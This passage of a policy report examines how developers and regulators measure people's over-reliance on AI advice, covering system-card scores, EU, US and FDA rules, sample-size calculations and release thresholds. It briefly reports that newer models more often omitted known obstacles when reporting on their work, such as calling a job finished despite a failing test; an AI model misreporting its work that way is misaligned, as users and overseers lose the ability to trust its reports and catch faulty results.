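| October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant, August version | 0.507 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant, October version | 0.976 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.945 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.938 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.785 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.955 |

The fall from 0.976 to 0.945 doesn't show that GPT-5.1 was worse than its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that policies, graders and test cases change over time, so readers generally shouldn't compare scores from different cards. Within the December results, the Thinking model improved a great deal and the Instant model hardly changed.

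GPT-5.2 Instant scored clearly lower than GPT-5.1 Instant on some other tests in the same set. For example, its score for handling hateful content fell from 0.897 to 0.802. OpenAI released it anyway, so a lower score on one of these tests evidently doesn't stop a release by itself.

### Emotional reliance among teenagers

By September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, emotional reliance was one of six categories in a separate set of tests for users under 18. OpenAI trains the model not to engage in romantic roleplay with teenagers or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. If a teenager seems to need support, the model should encourage them to contact parents, teachers or other trusted people. Astra did better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, although the largest gains were in eating disorders and in age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges.

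OpenAI ran these tests with its protections for teenagers switched on, so the scores measure the model and those protections together. It ran its general safety tests on the model without the surrounding safeguards. ChatGPT also encourages teenagers to take breaks during long sessions, but a test that grades replies can't show whether teenagers take them.

OpenAI has since added more tests of what its models write about mental health. Its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a benchmark, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, for grading replies in realistic conversations, including ones about everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update to two other models, has a section on this benchmark and another on tests with adversarial simulated users, though simulated users are doubtful substitutes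 for people.

The October update also reports how the models perform on cases that users had flagged. These cases come from real use, which is an advantage over invented questions, but they are an unrepresentative sample for measuring over-reliance. A user who flags an answer because it is wrong has noticed the error, and the most harmful errors are the ones nobody notices, so a model could improve on every flagged case and still mislead as many people as before.

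### Test results that do change a release

Developers do act on some results in their system cards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviews the card OpenAI published with its newest models in November 2026. OpenAI found that the models resisted jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards) less well than before, and it adjusted which high-risk requests they would refuse. This report classifies that as a release with a change.

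Some results affect how a developer handles a model before release. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of ability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's rules then required safeguards even for internal use. The company encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored the model's work, added alignment tests that could block internal use, and paused work that didn't meet the new requirements.

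Anthropic used a different kind of restriction for a model it released in September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) describes two forms of the model. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards that prevent certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, where the same knowledge can help or harm. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with a different level of safeguards.

These decisions all concern what a model can do or will do when asked. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists three tracked categories of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. How well users judge the model's advice is not one of them, so OpenAI has no threshold for it there.

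One finding about GPT-6.2 does bear on reliance. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. If a coding agent can't get a test to pass but reports the job as finished, its user loses the clearest sign that something is wrong and will probably find it harder to tell good work from bad. OpenAI measured the models' behavior. Finding out how many more faulty results people accept because of it would take an experiment with users.

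Developers can run such experiments. Anthropic planted dangerous commands in its coding study, and OpenAI worked with Penda Health on the first study of warnings in Kenyan clinics. Both studies measured people using a particular product, and the Kenyan study used a model that OpenAI had already released.

The launch page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's newest general model, prominently lists scores of 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of paid freelance work. Both scores measure the model's own output. In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, the quality of a model's own output was a poor guide to how well people did with it.

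### Manipulation as a precedent

Google DeepMind has gone furthest towards making a model's influence on people part of its release process. In September 2025, it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks (Google DeepMind, 2025). It defined a "critical capability level", a point at which a model could do serious damage without further safeguards. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, over the course of their interactions with it.

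Google DeepMind has studied manipulation with human participants. It describes its manipulation evaluations as the foundation for how it tests models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and calls the capability level for manipulation exploratory (Google DeepMind, 2026). Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four risk domains, alongside weapons, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The current *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated April 2026, still covers manipulation as a form of misuse. Under the framework, the company identifies a risk, assesses it before and after adding safeguards, and then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

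So a large developer already has a process in which evidence from human participants can count towards a decision about a model. But unlike a reliance test, a manipulation test measures whether a model can push people in a harmful direction when someone wants it to. People can over-rely on a model without anyone trying to influence them. The man who replaced salt with bromide was harmed although nobody had targeted him or misused ChatGPT.

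A manipulation test also doesn't need to establish whether ordinary advice is correct. That makes it easier to run on political or personal questions, but it means the amount of influence can't measure appropriate reliance. Like the switch rate, a count of changed minds would make model B in the running example look nearly twice as worrying as model A, although most of the changes are corrections. To measure appropriate reliance, researchers would have to record which changes were for the better.

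In 2024, OpenAI's framework tracked a comparable category, persuasion. OpenAI tested GPT-4o partly by comparing how far political messages from the model and from humans shifted people's opinions. Persuasion isn't among the three categories OpenAI tracked for GPT-6.2.

Other developers test for manipulation differently. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses it as one of three dual-use capabilities, alongside cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Anthropic's influence test was inconclusive, partly because it used simulated targets. The table compares Google DeepMind's tests with OpenAI's three main treatments of reliance.

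| Developer and subject | Human participants | What the result describes | Stated effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, over-reliance on GPT-4 | Early studies, with no details | A risk, in words only | None |
| OpenAI, emotional reliance on GPT-5 | None | Share of replies that follow policy | None (the update was already in use) |
| OpenAI, emotional reliance among under-18s on GPT-6 Astra | None | How well replies follow standards for teenagers | None |
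| Google DeepMind, harmful manipulation | Yes | Whether a model can change beliefs and behaviour | Informs the assessment of severe risks |

None of OpenAI's three entries includes an agreement rate, a switch rate or an over-reliance rate.

### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act deals with over-reliance more directly than any other law. Article 14 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, described in the Act as a tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output.

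People can know about a bias and still show it, just as a general warning about ChatGPT's mistakes didn't change how medical students used its advice. Article 14 sets no maximum rate of over-reliance or method for measuring it. A provider could use a reliance experiment as evidence that oversight works, but might also try to comply through training and clear instructions. The article doesn't mention the opposite problem of overseers rejecting good advice.

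The Act goes beyond awareness for one use, identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Berger and colleagues simulated a similar procedure, but their second person never sees the AI's answer. This difference matters because two people who both know the answer may both defer to it.

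The high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Under that timetable, no provider would have to meet Article 14 yet.

Even when it applies, Article 14 will affect most chatbot developers only indirectly. It regulates systems intended for particular uses, and a general chatbot isn't high-risk just because people ask it about their symptoms. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's language model is normally the one responsible for designing the tool for oversight.

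Developers of general-purpose models have separate obligations under the Act, and they can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet them. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and names four risks that developers must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers that sign the code must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and they can't release a model if its risk is above that level. The code also lists studies with human participants among the methods they can use.

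Over-reliance isn't one of the four risks. The code describes manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, which excludes a model that is simply wrong and convincing. Developers must also look for other risks that could affect public health or society on a large scale, so a developer could decide that over-reliance on medical advice qualifies. The code leaves that initial judgement to the developer.

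### What US rules and standards require

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a risk profile for generative AI in July 2024. The profile is voluntary, but it describes reliance problems more fully than the EU's rules do. One of its 12 risks, "human-AI configuration", includes over-reliance, automation bias, emotional entanglement with AI systems, and aversion to algorithms, which can lead people to reject good advice. NIST suggests involving users in testing, and monitoring the outcomes when people and AI work together. It doesn't specify which research measures developers should use, so two developers could follow the profile and still publish figures that aren't comparable.

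Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of the most computationally demanding models to publish a report when they release a new one, including its intended uses and any restrictions on them. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and follow the safety frameworks they have published.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve specified dangers, such as weapons, serious crimes a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. If a chatbot's mistaken health advice led thousands of people to harm themselves one at a time, as the man with the bromide did, those cases would not meet the definition.

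## Should reliance results appear in system cards, and should they be able to hold up a release?

A developer that has measured reliance could publish the result in its system card. It could also change the model, the interface or the warnings in response, or withhold the model until the result reaches a set level. A rough result may justify publication or a clearer warning, but delaying a useful model requires better evidence, because the delay does harm if the problem isn't real.

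### The case for each proposal

Ibrahim and colleagues want developers to make measuring over-reliance central to how they build and deploy language models. They argue that regulators can't apply rules about over-reliance without precise measures of when and where it happens. They don't ask for results in system cards or for a release threshold, but publication follows from their argument, since regulators can't use figures that companies keep to themselves. They also suggest giving the public simpler summaries of how well models perform, because few people know what a score of 85% on an academic benchmark means for them. A summary such as "When this model wrongly contradicted people, six in ten gave up a correct answer" would be easier to understand.

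*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) supports testing with human participants more generally. Citing a 2025 paper by Weidinger and colleagues, it argues that benchmarks, leaderboards and audits can't give assurance about how a system will perform for different groups of users. It offers 33 guidelines for experiments that randomly assign who gets access to AI, partly because the results inform deployment decisions.

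One objection is that over-reliance may not cause enough harm to deserve this attention. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and counted a case as over-reliance only if all three agreed. The number of such cases rose between 2015 and 2025, while their share of all reported incidents stayed steady. The rise may only reflect wider use of AI, and the database misses cases where people follow bad advice and never find out. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is limited, partly because good measures are lacking. Limited evidence is a good reason to measure reliance and publish the results, but a weak reason to block a release.

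Changing a product is easier to justify, because a developer can reword a warning with little effort and undo the change if it doesn't help. Kim and colleagues urge developers to test ways of reducing over-reliance, including word choice, with users before release. Few designers would have predicted, for example, that first-person hedges would reduce agreement more than impersonal ones. Kim and colleagues also ask policymakers to allow diverse and flexible approaches, which would be hard to combine with one fixed threshold for everyone.

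The main argument for a threshold is that publishing a bad result doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. OpenAI published lower scores for GPT-5.2 Instant on several safety tests and released the model anyway. A developer that commits to a limit in advance will find it harder to explain away a bad result as the launch date approaches.

However, holding back a model also has drawbacks. In the running example, people make 92 fewer mistakes per 1,000 decisions with model A than with no AI. But people seldom have to go without AI when a developer holds back a model, because they can keep using its previous model or switch to a competitor's. A threshold should therefore compare the new model with whatever people would otherwise use.

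### How large does a test have to be?

Suppose a developer wants to know whether people accept more wrong advice from a new model than from the old one. It counts only the decisions in which a person was right at first and the AI was wrong, since these are the chances to be misled. If the true rates of adopting the wrong advice are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of chances needed for each model is about

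(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it will detect a real difference of this size four times in five. Telling a rate of 20% from one of 30% requires about 290 chances per model, and telling 20% from 25% requires about 1,090. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter limit on false alarms, 0.5%, for new claims about cause and effect. Under that limit, telling 20% from 30% would require about 490 chances per model.

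In the running example, the AI is wrong 20% of the time and people's first answer is right in 70% of those cases, so people could be misled in only 14% of decisions. Getting 290 such cases takes about 2,100 decisions per model. If the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, the share falls to 1.4% and the test needs about 21,000 decisions.

These figures assume that every decision comes from a different person. Asking each person 20 questions is cheaper, but a trusting person will tend to accept one error after another, so 20 answers from one person tell researchers less than 20 answers from different people. To allow for this, researchers can multiply the number of decisions by

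1 + (questions per person − 1) × (share of decisions that count) × (correlation between one person's answers)

The table assumes a correlation of 0.2. Its last row shows a test in which researchers plant errors so that half the advice is wrong.

| Test | Share of decisions that count | Decisions per model, one per person | Decisions per model, 20 per person | People per model, 20 questions each |
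|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong 20% of the time | 14% | 2,100 | 3,200 | 160 |
| AI wrong 2% of the time | 1.4% | 21,000 | 22,000 | 1,100 |
| Planted errors, half the advice wrong | 35% | 830 | 1,900 | 100 |

For a model that is wrong 2% of the time, planting errors reduces the number of people needed from about 1,100 to about 100. It also makes the test less realistic, because the errors are invented and far too frequent. Using the model's own errors would avoid invented ones, but they would still be too frequent, and experts would have to grade about 5,000 answers to find 100 of them.

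Planting many errors also leaves fewer cases in which the AI could correct someone. If half the advice is wrong, the 830 decisions in the last row include only about 125 such cases, too few to measure RAIR as precisely as RSR. If 30% were wrong, about 1,400 decisions would include 290 cases for each measure.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects this kind of calculation for uplift studies, which measure how much AI helps people perform a task. It argues that formal tests make little sense because nobody currently uses such studies for "go/no-go" decisions, and that researchers should aim for a rich description of how AI changes what people do. A description is more useful to a developer that wants to improve its product, because a rate of 30% doesn't explain why people accepted the errors. But a developer making a go/no-go decision needs to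 know how easily the result could have arisen by chance.

### How US regulators test software that reads medical images

In the United States, some medical software must already be shown to improve human performance before it can be sold. A binding rule in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) requires manufacturers of software that analyses medical images to supply test results showing that it "improves reader performance", which means that clinicians interpret images better with it than without it. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), an advisory guidance document from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains how to run such tests for software that marks possible abnormalities in scans and X-rays.

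In a typical reader study, clinicians interpret the same images with and without the software. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between viewings of the same image so that clinicians don't remember it. When the software's marks appear depends on how clinicians will use the product. If they will consult it as a second opinion, they read the image before seeing the marks, as in most reliance experiments. If the marks will be available from the start, the study shows them from the start. The same reasoning supports showing the advice immediately to at least one group in a chatbot test.

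The FDA recommends that companies define success before the study begins. It also wants margins of error to reflect differences between clinicians and between images, because a study of five doctors can't show how most doctors will perform, however many images they read. Chatbot tests likewise need enough people and enough questions. If a test uses only eight questions, adding thousands of participants won't show how people respond to other questions.

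Diseases can be as rare in ordinary scans as errors are in a good model's answers, so the FDA lets companies add abnormal or difficult images to their studies. It warns that clinicians may notice how common disease is in the study and change how they read. It also advises against choosing images based on how the software performed on them, which is how researchers choose cases when they show participants a model's known errors. The FDA's advice makes sense for a study of overall improvement, since a company could choose the images its software handles best. RSR concerns only cases where the AI is wrong, so choosing those cases doesn't distort it in the same way. But choosing them means that accuracy in a planted-error study can't directly show whether a model helps people overall.

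The FDA also addresses the worry that companies will game a score that affects sales. It discourages them from testing changed software on images they have used before. If they reuse images, they should limit how often, recruit new clinicians each time, log every use, and withhold individual results from the people developing the software. They should also report results on old and new images separately, since a much better score on the old ones would suggest they had tuned the software to the test. An AI developer could adopt all these precautions.

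Passing such a test doesn't guarantee appropriate reliance. Innolitics summarises a reader study of dental software that used 379 X-rays, half of them showing signs of disease around a tooth's root. With the software, the share of individual abnormalities that readers found rose by 16.2 percentage points, but the share of healthy images they correctly judged clear appears to have fallen from 83.2% to 76.1%. The software alone achieved 82.2%, so readers using it did worse on healthy images than either readers or software alone. The trade-off may be worthwhile if missing disease is much worse than a false alarm, but a dentist needs both figures to judge.

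Much of the precedent doesn't transfer to a general chatbot. Software for chest X-rays has one task and one kind of user, and a biopsy can sometimes show whether a reading was correct. The FDA recognises the difficulty in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026 that sets no policy. As Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the FDA thinks generative AI devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs for the usual testing on a representative sample. It is considering an approach inspired by how doctors qualify, in which a product would first take benchmark tests and then have its performance confirmed in clinical use. An AI developer could similarly test reliance within a few important subjects, such as medicines and debt, without claiming that the results apply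 to others.

### Products built by other companies

Model developers can fairly object that they don't control how other companies present their models. A hospital's software may add warnings or remove the model's hedges, and either could change how much users rely on the advice. The FDA's discussion paper addresses this by proposing to evaluate the product users see rather than the underlying model. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the medical product's manufacturer would be responsible for that evaluation. Model developers could voluntarily give the FDA information about their models, for example in model cards, and manufacturers could refer to it in their applications.

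The same division of work would suit reliance testing. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own chat apps, so they can test those without waiting for anyone else. For models they sell to other companies, they could publish results for a standard interface and state clearly that other interfaces may give different results.

The objection also supports more reporting in one respect. The model behind a product may change within months of a company testing that product. Covington notes that the FDA has asked how manufacturers could detect and respond to such updates, for instance through contracts or technical controls. If a developer told its customers that people accept more wrong answers from the new version, those customers would know to retest their products.

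### Keeping up with releases

Some developers release new models only a few months apart, which is too little time for a trial like those in the Kenyan clinics. An online study of 100 or 200 people per model can finish within days, but preparing it takes longer because experts have to grade the new model's answers. Developers can choose the questions and recruit participants in advance, but they often keep changing a model until shortly before release, so they can't collect its errors until it is nearly ready.

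Medical regulators have faced similar pressure. The Australian company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt some radiology software from review before sale, and the FDA refused in April 2026. Its reasons included differences in performance between products and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA also said approval of one product may not show that its manufacturer is competent to develop the next. The FDA suggested change control plans, in which a company agrees beforehand which changes it may make and how it will test them.

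An AI developer could write a similar plan for itself. The developer might repeat the full reliance test whenever it changes how a model expresses confidence or trains the model further on human ratings, and run a smaller check after other updates.

Developers could also release a model first and measure reliance later. Covington reports that the FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for strong monitoring afterwards. A general chatbot's logs contain little evidence about reliance, so that monitoring would have to include a limited release with random assignment.

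### Choosing a threshold

Researchers have not agreed on an acceptable rate of over-reliance, and a single figure would be hard to defend. A requirement that users follow wrong advice no more than 25% of the time might be too strict for film recommendations and too lenient for drug doses. A developer could also meet the requirement by choosing easier test questions.

The federal rule on medical images avoids this problem by requiring an improvement over clinicians working alone. That standard can still be demanding. The language models in the medical study by Bean and colleagues would have failed it, because people did worse with them than without them.

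A developer could also require that a new model cause no more over-reliance than the old one. But if the rule holds up a release only when a study finds a statistically significant increase, the easiest way to pass is to run a small study. With 30 chances to be misled per model, a study would miss a real rise from 20% to 30% about six times in seven. A better rule would require the developer to show that any increase is smaller than a stated margin, because a small study would then usually fail. If both models' true rate is 20% and the margin is 10 points, the developer needs about 250 chances per model to show this.

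Small increases could still add up. A model that is 5 points worse than its predecessor might pass, and four such releases would raise the rate by 20 points. The developer should therefore also compare each new model with a fixed earlier model or with people not using AI.

Letting developers repeat a test would weaken any threshold. A model whose true result lies exactly on the limit has about an even chance of passing each time, so a developer that tests it three times and reports only the best result would pass about 87.5% of the time. Developers should publish every attempt, including those on versions they later changed.

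The margin and the weight given to missed corrections remain value judgements. A rule based only on wrong advice would block model B in favour of model A, even though model B's users make fewer mistakes overall. For a general chatbot, a bad result could instead lead to a written explanation or a change to the product, with the release delayed only for large increases on high-stakes subjects. A product sold specifically for medical advice has a defined task and known users, so a firm threshold is easier to justify.

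### Will better models solve the problem?

Over-reliance might fade by itself if models keep making fewer mistakes, but Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the remaining mistakes become harder to notice. Both claims can be true. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, while the share of errors that people accept rises from 30% to 80%. People then act on 1.6 errors per 100 answers instead of 3, so they are safer per answer even though they catch a much smaller share of the errors.

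The total harm could still grow if people ask more questions or trust the model with more serious ones. In this example, the number of errors people act on would rise again once they asked roughly twice as many questions. Ibrahim and colleagues also argue that AI systems should have human oversight for legal and social reasons, however capable they become, and someone who can't spot a system's errors can't oversee it well.

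Under-reliance also does more harm as models improve, because people who ignore them miss more good advice. Clinicians in Kenya already ignored many warnings that experts considered sound. A developer with a very accurate model might therefore learn more from RAIR than from RSR, and it could measure RAIR with little effort, since it wouldn't need to find many model errors.

Nobody can settle this disagreement without comparable reliance results from successive models, so developers have good reason to start publishing those results before anyone agrees on a threshold.

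### What a useful report would state

A system card could report the main results in a short table. In the example below, model B is the new model and model A is its predecessor. Each model is tested with 1,000 people, who answer one question each. The figures after "±" are 95% margins of error.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Yes/no health questions, drawn at random from a set the developer had not seen |
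| Participants | 2,000 adults without medical training, assigned at random to the old or new model |
| Interface | The public chat app with its usual warnings; people answered before seeing the advice |
| Source of errors | The model's own answers, 20% of them wrong |
| RAIR | 80% ± 5 |
| RSR | 40% ± 8 |
| Accuracy | People alone 70%, AI alone 80%, people with the AI 80.8% |
| Change in RAIR from previous model | +30 points ± 8 |
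| Change in RSR from previous model | −40 points ± 10 |
| Change in accuracy of people with the AI | +1.6 points ± 3.5 |

The change in accuracy is small enough to be due to chance, but RAIR and RSR both changed by far more than their margins of error. A developer that published only accuracy could therefore say that the new model made no measurable difference.

A few sentences below the table could cover the rest. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* observes that studies often leave out the exact model version, the prompts and settings, and any departures from the original plan. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, recommends saying what a study is too small to show. In this example, the developer would have to state that the study can't detect a 2-point change in accuracy. STREAM also warns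 that people in a comparison group may encounter AI anyway, because search engines now include it, so the report should state what those people had access to.

The rule on medical images, reproduced in FindLaw's *Medical image analyzer*, requires the product's labelling to describe situations in which the software may fail, as well as summarise the tests. A system card could likewise list the kinds of wrong answer that participants accepted most often. That would help companies building on the model decide where to add checks and give users a more specific warning than a general reminder that AI can make mistakes.
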